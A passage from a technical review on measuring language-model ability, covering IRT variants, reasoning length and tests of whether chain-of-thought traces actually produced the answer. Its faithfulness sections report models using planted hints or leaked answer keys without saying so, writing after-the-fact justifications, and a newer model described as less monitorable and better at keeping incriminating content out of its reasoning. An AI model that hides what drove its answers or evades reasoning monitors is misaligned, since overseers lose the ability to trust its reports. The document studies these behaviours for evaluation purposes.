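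In simulations with 100 items of equal discrimination, Beta-IRT recovered the difficulties almost perfectly from two test takers, while binary IRT needed at least 64. But the simulated probabilities had a standard error of only 0.01. At a pass rate of 50%, a researcher would need 2,500 runs per test taker on each item to reach that accuracy, or 5,000 runs per item for two test takers, compared with 64 for binary IRT. Beta-IRT therefore needs fewer test takers but more runs, unless the probabilities come directly from the model's output. The simulation also assumes that every model follows the item response curve almost exactly. In real data, some items are unusually hard for particular models, and more runs do not remove these deviations.

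Truong and colleagues also collected real data, with up to 2,500 answers per question from each of 12 models on 120 questions. They calibrated the items on eight models and used only 50 runs per question from the other four. They then predicted the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − μ)^k. Beta-IRT's predictions were more accurate than those from the raw pass rates for nearly all combinations of model and benchmark. They consider this result preliminary because the sample of models is small.

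A second dataset contained the answer probabilities of 6,612 partly trained models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. The task was to use 50 questions per benchmark to predict which training data would produce the best larger model. Beta-IRT did as well as the best established method on three benchmarks and better on four. It found no usable trend on the other three, where the items were too similar in difficulty and discrimination.

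Beta-IRT has trouble with pass rates of exactly 0 or 1, where the logarithm of the Beta density is undefined or infinite. Truong and colleagues removed questions with extremely low pass rates and suggested zero-inflated or beta-binomial models for future work. A beta-binomial model would also account for the number of runs behind each pass rate, which a single κ does not.

### Fractional responses

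*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* uses the same two-parameter curve but makes no assumption about the distribution around it. For a response q between 0 and 1, the fit maximizes the sum of

$$q_{ij}\ln\mu_{ij}+(1-q_{ij})\ln(1-\mu_{ij})$$

When q is 0 or 1, the expression is the ordinary IRT log-likelihood. When q is 0.7, it is highest at μ = 0.7. The method requires only that the average response follow the curve, so q can be exactly 0 or 1, and the same analysis can include both models that output probabilities and models that output only answers.

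In the simulations, adding 50 test takers with probabilities to 100 with binary answers improved the item parameter estimates slightly more than adding another 100 with binary answers. Adding a few test takers with binary answers to 100 with probabilities made the estimates worse, because every response has the same weight, however noisy it is. These results depend on a design choice to make the simulated probabilities less variable than the binary answers.

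The application fits each of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, separately. It combines 6,465 model entries that have only probabilities, 57 that have only answers and 22 that have both. For those 22, the answers generally gave higher ability estimates than the probabilities. Much of the gap comes from how a response is defined. A model that assigns a probability of 0.55 to the right option on every item averages 0.55 but answers every item correctly. Scoring each model's most probable option as right or wrong, instead of using the probability, brought accuracy much closer to that in the binary data. Researchers who combine the two formats can therefore mistake a difference in format for a difference in ability.

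The method worked least well on mathematics. Average discrimination was 1.93 in high school government and politics but 0.16 in high school mathematics, where 121 of 270 items had zero discrimination. The models had to answer without working anything out first, which may explain why the mathematics items separated them poorly.

Reasoning models write a trace before they answer, so they give no direct probability for the answer given only the question. The probability measured after one trace applies only to that trace, and it is often close to 0 or 1 because the trace has already stated a result. A pass rate over repeated runs is the better choice for these models because it averages over traces.

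### Comparison with reasoning length

| Signal | Extra cost | Access required | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning length | None | Token count | The correlation with ability holds for every model |
| Step marks | Grading every trace | Full text | Milestones are comparable, and the model allows for dependence between them |
| Process labels | Labeling every trace | Full text | A label means the same for every model |
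| Token entropy | Little during the run | Token probabilities throughout the trace | As for length, plus information that length lacks |
| Measured step importance | Dozens of continuations per step | Ability to restart from a partial trace | Changing the outcome is what matters |
| Pass rate | Repeated runs | Final answers | Average success follows the IRT curve |
| Answer probability | None | Probabilities of the options | The model can answer without reasoning first |

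For closed models, length and pass rates are usually the only practical options. Wordiness alone can raise a score based on length, but it cannot raise a pass rate, because only runs with correct answers count.

Nobody appears to have compared these signals with reasoning length on the same models and items. Xu and colleagues compare LaRT with IRT on single answers, and the work on pass rates and probabilities doesn't include length in its baselines. LaRT's equations suggest that a few repeated runs would compete strongly with length, because at ρ = −0.8 all the lengths on a test are worth at most about five well-matched answers.

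That estimate overstates the value of repeated runs on the same items, because the runs share whatever makes an item unusually hard or easy for that model. Beta-IRT can allow for this if the researcher estimates κ from the data. With κ = 9, for example, a pass rate carries about as much information as ten independent answers, however many runs it summarizes.

A fair comparison of response lengths and pass rates would give each method the same number of tokens. After calibrating the items on other models, a researcher could run a new model once on 30 items and estimate its ability from the answers and their lengths, or run it twice on 15 of those items and use the pass rates. The researcher would then check which estimate better predicts the model's answers to further items. A third estimate, from the 30 answers without their lengths, would show whether either method predicts better than single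 answers alone.

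## Testing whether the visible reasoning produced the answer

Reasoning length can help predict ability even if the trace is unfaithful, just as shoe size helps predict a child's vocabulary. De Varda and colleagues made a similar point in their reply to Hu. But anyone who grades the steps of a trace, or infers effort, strategy or understanding from it, assumes that the written steps contributed to the answer.

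Researchers test whether the visible reasoning produced the answer by planting a hint, inserting an error, stopping the trace early or reading the model's internal activations. Each experiment examines a different link between trace and answer, so a model can do well on one and badly on another.

### Planting a hint

In a hint test, the researcher asks a multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with a hint that points to a wrong option. The hint might be that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model's answer changes to C, the researcher assumes that the hint caused the change and checks whether the trace mentions the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of these runs in which the trace mentions it.

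Turpin and colleagues established the approach in 2023. According to *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, they compared similar prompts that differed in one biasing feature. The feature affected the answers but never appeared in the explanations. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave two reasoning models six kinds of hint. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of runs and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

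*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA and 41,832 runs. Five of the six hints added text to the question, and they moved the answer to the hinted option in 10,276 runs. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each trace relied on the hint. It judged that 69.7% of these traces did, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the difference between models.

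Young also scored the traces with a keyword search, backed by a panel of three other models for unclear cases:

| Hint | Influenced runs | Rate, Sonnet judge | Rate, keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this option in an earlier conversation" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
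| What the automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without authorization | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods differ most on the professor's opinion. A trace that only repeats the opinion passes the keyword search, but the Sonnet judge also had to decide whether the trace depended on it. The method also changes the models' ranking, with Qwen3.5-27B seventh under Sonnet and first under the keywords and panel. Rates are also hard to compare across studies. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in Anthropic's. Young attributes the higher rate to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment.

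The Sonnet rates may be too low. Young cut the reasoning text to 4,000 characters, or roughly 1,200 tokens, before the panel judged it, while OLMo-3-7B-Think's median trace had 3,818 tokens. In Young's examples, models often mention the hint only after working through the question. If Sonnet received the same shortened text, it missed mentions after the cutoff, mostly in the models that write the most.

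Some answers also change for reasons other than the hint. The sixth hint added no text and only moved a wrong option to position A, yet 186 answers switched to that option. If as many of the 650 runs under the "earlier conversation" hint (29%) switched by chance, the rate among the rest would be about 50% instead of 35.5%. The same correction would raise the rate for the unauthorized answer key only from 79% to 84%.

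### Thinking tokens and final answers

In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) used nearly the same runs to compare the reasoning trace with the final answer. This time Young used only a keyword search to determine whether each text mentioned the hint.

| Where the hint's keywords appear | Share of 10,506 runs |
|---|---|
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
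| Neither | 11.8% |

An evaluator who reads only final answers would therefore miss most of the mentions. This matters for closed models, which return the answer and at most a summary of the trace.

The gap is weaker evidence that models conceal the hint than it appears. In the models with the largest gaps, the final answer was usually a single letter, which leaves no room to mention the hint. The keywords also include common words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which are more likely to turn up by chance in thousands of tokens of reasoning than in a short answer. Some cases are harder to explain this way. On a question about catheters in diabetic patients, DeepSeek-R1's trace supported option B, but its answer gave a physiological argument for the hinted option D that was not in the trace.

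A hint test covers only one known influence on the answer, and only the runs in which the answer switched. According to *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, models keep their original answer in 67% to 76% of cases, and many of them also fail to mention the hint in those cases. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can omit a hint without being unfaithful, because no readable narrative can include everything that went into a computation. Newer models also follow hints less often, which leaves fewer runs to examine. Anthropic has called its own hint tests less informative for this reason, although *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* disputes that they have stopped working.

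### Clues that require written reasoning

A model can use a hint such as "the answer is C" without writing anything down, so its visible reasoning need not mention the hint. In response to the hint studies, METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) used clues that were harder to work out. Some required arithmetic, and others hid the answer in a brainteaser inside an email. The questions were mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The model had failed each one in all ten attempts without a clue, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue.

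METR counted a trace as faithful if it mentioned the clue or showed every major step in working it out. In 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without written reasoning, only three traces plausibly did neither. But METR checked by hand only the traces that o3 had flagged as unfaithful, so the count leaves out any that o3 missed. METR also needed an unusual prompt to make the models use the clues reliably, and this prompt may have made them mention the clues more often. Under a stricter definition that requires the trace to mention the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues.

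METR then had o3 read each trace without seeing the clue and judge whether the model had used one. It caught 99.3% of the runs with a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the runs without one. This works well when clues are common. If only 2% of a benchmark's answers had leaked, about two-thirds of the flags would be false alarms, so an evaluator would have to investigate each one.

For psychometric use, METR's result supports analyzing reasoning traces on items that a model can't solve without writing out its reasoning. These often include competition mathematics problems but usually not questions that test recall.

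### Inserting an error

If the written steps determine the answer, a wrong step should often lead to a wrong answer. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps. They put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The error could be a changed number or, on a knowledge question, a confident claim that a wrong option is right. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B-IT:

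| Benchmark | Normal accuracy | Wrong answers after the inserted error |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

On easy problems, the model nearly always reached the right answer despite the error. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed a similar pattern. The pattern was weaker in a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 7 billion parameters, which was less likely to carry errors through to the answer. Much larger models may not behave the same way.

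GSM8K was the only benchmark in the table with changed numbers, so Jia and Mu ran two more combinations to separate the effect of difficulty from that of the kind of error. Text errors on GSM8K led to a wrong answer in 6.5% of cases, and changed numbers in BIG-Bench Hard's multistep arithmetic did so in 64.5%. They conclude that difficulty matters far more than the kind of error, but the kind of error also made a large difference on the arithmetic task, where text errors led to a wrong answer in at most 24.2% of cases.

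A model may also answer wrongly after an inserted error for other reasons. Models fail more often on hard questions anyway, and they can make a new mistake when continuing from altered text. Jia and Mu found that continuations ending in a wrong answer reused more of the inserted words, which suggests that the error caused many of the failures. A researcher could measure failures with other causes by replacing the same step with a correct paraphrase and counting how often the answer still changes.

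A right answer is also ambiguous. It doesn't prove that the trace was irrelevant, because the model can recompute the result from the steps before the error, which are still in the text. The judge also couldn't reliably distinguish errors the model ignored from errors it corrected. Among runs that did not end in a wrong answer, the share labeled "ignored" ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on the judge's instructions.

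Du and colleagues, who measured the importance of steps by resampling, also found a relation with difficulty. Almost all responses to the AIME problems contained at least one step that changed the likely outcome, while fewer responses to easier benchmarks did.

### Stopping the trace early

*Thinking Past the Answer* cut traces short, made the model answer from what remained, and compared those answers with the answer key. To test faithfulness, researchers instead compare them with the model's answer after the full trace. Lanham and colleagues introduced this test for Claude models in 2023, along with tests that inserted mistakes into the trace or paraphrased it. They found that reliance on the trace varied greatly between tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham et al., 2024) adjusted a faithfulness measure for models' preferences for particular answer options.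 The adjusted measure correlated strongly with accuracy (R² = 0.74), so it may partly measure ability. Adding a faithfulness rate to an IRT model as separate evidence therefore risks counting ability twice.

Several studies from 2026 use forced answers to measure how much a model writes after its answer has settled. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026), between 41% and 52% of reasoning tokens in five models came after the first step at which the forced answer matched the final one. This count can be too high, because an early match may be luck and the model may change its answer again later. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) counts only the tokens after the last change of answer and still finds about 50%.

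The forced answer is only the model's best guess at that point, and it can match the final answer even when the model could still end up with a different one. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) therefore let three models continue from each cut and counted how many continuations reached the original answer. The median share that did so first reached 90% between 40% and 80% of the way through the reasoning, depending on the model and the version of the task. It rose by 11 to 44 percentage points around the first passage in which the model tried out the eventual solution. Traces were also longer for puzzles on which a search procedure met more dead ends. Much of the length of the traces on these puzzles seems to reflect real search.

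The tokens after the settling point may still be useful. Forced answers show only that these tokens did not change the answer in the run being studied, and a check that finds no mistake in one run might catch one in another.

### Reading the answer from activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answer from the part of the trace written so far. They compared the probes with forced answers and with a monitor, another language model that read the text and reported which option, if any, the trace had reached. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b on MMLU and GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA.

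On MMLU, the probes and forced answers predicted the final answer well from the beginning, and the monitor caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. The probes and the monitor improved at almost the same rate there for DeepSeek-R1, but some of the gap between them remained for gpt-oss-120b. In the DeepSeek-R1 family, the final answer on MMLU was readable earliest in the largest model, which has 671 billion parameters.

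Even when the answer was readable early, some of the text carried information. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU, the probe was at least 90% confident from the first step to the last. Backtracking, reconsideration and sudden realizations made up 2.0% of the steps in these traces and 4.5% in the others, so they are not just a habit of style. But they did not reliably coincide with shifts in the probe's prediction, so a researcher can't use them to tell when the model changed its answer.

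When a probe finds information about the answer in the activations, the model may still be using the trace. The probe may have detected an early preference that later steps confirm or overturn. Probes also require access to the model's internals, so they can't be used on closed models.

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) used probes to stop each trace where its answer appeared to settle. Stopping every trace at a fixed fraction of its length, matched to the probes' average, lost more accuracy on every unfamiliar dataset, most of all on AIME 2025. The settling point must vary considerably between traces, so researchers can't correct trace lengths by removing a fixed percentage.

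### GPT-6 Astra

Faithfulness rates for open-weight models may not apply to the newest closed ones. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra states that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well an observer can detect a model's behavior from its reasoning, which is related to faithfulness but not identical. OpenAI found that Astra was better able to control its reasoning text and less likely to include incriminating information in it, but notes that the evidence comes largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation, which reports the decline at most output lengths.

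Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes Astra as using looped Transformers, which pass data through the same layers repeatedly before producing a token. If the number of passes varies, two traces with the same token count can involve different amounts of computation, which would make token count a worse measure of computation.

### What settled answers do to length

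Suppose a model's answer settles after 500 tokens but the trace runs to 2,000. The natural log of 2,000 is 1.39 (ln 4) higher than the log of 500. If this difference in logs were the same in every trace, it would raise LaRT's estimate of each item's average log length, ω, by 1.39 and would not change any ability estimate.

If the surplus differs between models, it changes their estimated speeds, τ. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, the share of tokens written after the answer settles ranges from 41% to 52%. If two models at the ends of this range do the same amount of reasoning before that point, the model with the larger share has log lengths 0.21 higher and, with φ = 0.6, a τ 0.34 lower. On a 30-item test like the one in the LaRT worked example, with ρ = −0.8, its ability estimate would be about 0.05 higher, a fifth of a standard error.

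This doesn't necessarily make the ability estimate less accurate. If more able models settle on an answer earlier and then write more checks, removing the surplus would discard information about ability. Only a test on unseen answers can determine whether the surplus helps or harms the estimate. Either way, τ would be a poor measure of how quickly the model reached its answer.

Length is a worse guide to difficulty when the surplus differs between items. Boppana and colleagues could stop DeepSeek-R1 early and keep 97% of its accuracy while saving 68% of the tokens on MMLU and 50% on GPQA-Diamond. If these savings approximate the surplus, full lengths understate how much more reasoning the harder GPQA-Diamond questions need than the MMLU questions, by a factor of about 1.6. The floor effect on trivial questions would increase this understatement.

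The surplus can also differ between right and wrong answers. *Concise-9B* (2026) forced an answer every 2,048 tokens. In its two sets of results, 65% and 67% of the thinking in correct traces came after the answer had settled, compared with 59% in both sets for traces that finished with a wrong answer. If these shares hold for typical traces, the surplus adds 0.16 to 0.22 more to the log length of correct answers than to that of wrong ones. Full lengths would then understate how much longer models reason before settling on a wrong answer than on a right one, and the estimate of δ in the extended joint model would be too small.

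### What unmentioned hints do to ability

IRT assumes that a right answer reflects ability. If a benchmark's prompt, metadata or test files reveal some of the answers, a model can get credit for items it couldn't otherwise solve. In the example with 14 right answers out of 30, one more right answer raised the ability estimate by about 0.09. Four leaked answers would raise it by roughly 0.35, more than the standard error of 0.26.

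Reasoning length probably wouldn't reveal the problem. In Young's comparison of traces and answers, median reasoning lengths were within 13% of one another for runs that mentioned the hint in both texts, only in the trace, or in neither. A within-model comparison found no significant difference between the first two groups. In the joint model, a run with this problem would count as a correct answer with a trace of normal length.

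If a model solves several very hard items but fails much easier ones, its answers do not fit the IRT curve, which is a good reason to inspect the hard items for leaks. This check fails if the whole test has leaked, because the model then looks very able.

### What rationalizations do to step scores

If a model settles on an answer and then writes steps to justify it, the marks for those steps partly repeat the mark for the answer. In the earlier example of 30 items with four marks each, treating the marks as independent gave a standard error of 0.17. If every set of marks only repeated the mark for its final answer, the true standard error would be 0.35, the same as without step scores. The calculated standard error would then be about half the true one, as if the test were four times as long, even though the step marks added no information.

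The usual correction, a random term for each trace, would account for much of this repetition, but it assumes that steps depend on each other equally for all test takers. Jia and Mu's results make that doubtful. The same item can be easy for a strong model, which gets the right answer whatever the trace contains, and hard for a weak one, which follows each written step. The marks would then add information for the weak model and mostly repeat the answer for the strong one. Estimating the dependence between marks separately for items that are easy and hard for a model would show whether this matters.

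Invented justifications cause a different error. A grader could give DeepSeek-R1's argument about catheters marks for steps that look sound, even though the argument had nothing to do with how the model chose its answer. Graders should therefore mark the reasoning trace, when it is available, rather than the explanation in the final answer.

### A check on a sample of items

An evaluator can run the following check on open-weight models. The numbers are suggestions and should be larger if the results will be used to support a claim about a specific model.

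1. **Choose the runs.** Take 40 items spread evenly across the range of estimated difficulty and run each model five times on every item. Use the settings of the main test, but raise the token limit until nearly all runs finish. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) shows why this matters. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, reasoning seemed to reduce a certain kind of wrong answer, but 31 of the 35 traces that appeared to avoid it had simply been cut off. With 4,096 tokens the benefit disappeared.

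2. **Find where each answer settles.** Stop each trace at 20 evenly spaced points and force an answer. The settling point is the first one from which every forced answer matches the final answer. This takes 4,000 forced answers per model, each only a few tokens long. For some traces, also let the model continue freely several times from the settling point, to see how firm the answer was.

3. **Refit the joint model.** Replace each full length with the number of tokens before the settling point, and compare the ability estimates and predictions of unseen answers. If the answer had already settled at the first cut, the exact number is unknown, so enter the run as shorter than that cut. The likelihood term is Φ((ln c − ω + φτ)/√λ), where c is the length at the cut. The item parameters should come from the same 40 items in both fits.

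4. **Plant hints.** Add a hint that points to a particular wrong answer, using questions with free numerical answers where possible to make lucky matches rare. Repeat the same number of runs without the hint to count how often the model gives that wrong answer anyway. If h hinted runs and c plain runs end in the hinted answer, and m of the hinted traces mention relying on the hint, the corrected rate is m/(h − c). With h = 120, c = 20 and m = 70, it is 70%, compared with 58% before the correction.

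5. **Insert errors if the analysis uses step scores.** Change one step in each of a sample of correct traces and let the model continue. Do the same with a correct paraphrase of that step. The difference between the two rates of wrong answers estimates how often the error itself changed the result.

The results should appear next to the ability estimate, with enough detail for a reader to see how much depends on the trace. This invented example shows one way to do it for a single model:

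| Result | Value |
|---|---|
| Ability, from answers alone | 0.37 (standard error 0.27) |
| Ability, with full reasoning lengths | 0.46 (standard error 0.26) |
| Ability, with lengths up to the settling point | 0.41 (standard error 0.26) |
| Tokens after the settling point | 55% overall; 70% on the easiest quarter of items, 35% on the hardest |
| Traces that mention relying on the hint | 70 of an estimated 100 influenced runs (judge: named model and prompt) |
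| Wrong answers after an inserted error | 30%, compared with 8% after a paraphrase |

Here the three ability estimates differ by less than a standard error, so the surplus tokens hardly affect the score. The trace matters more on the hard items, where the evaluator would have better reason to use step scores. When reporting the hint result, the evaluator should always name the judge and give its instructions, because the rates Young reported changed so much with the method.

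For closed models, an evaluator can usually run only the hint test, and only on the final answer or a summary of the trace. The report should list the other tests as "not tested", since a missing result is not evidence for or against the hidden reasoning having produced the answer.
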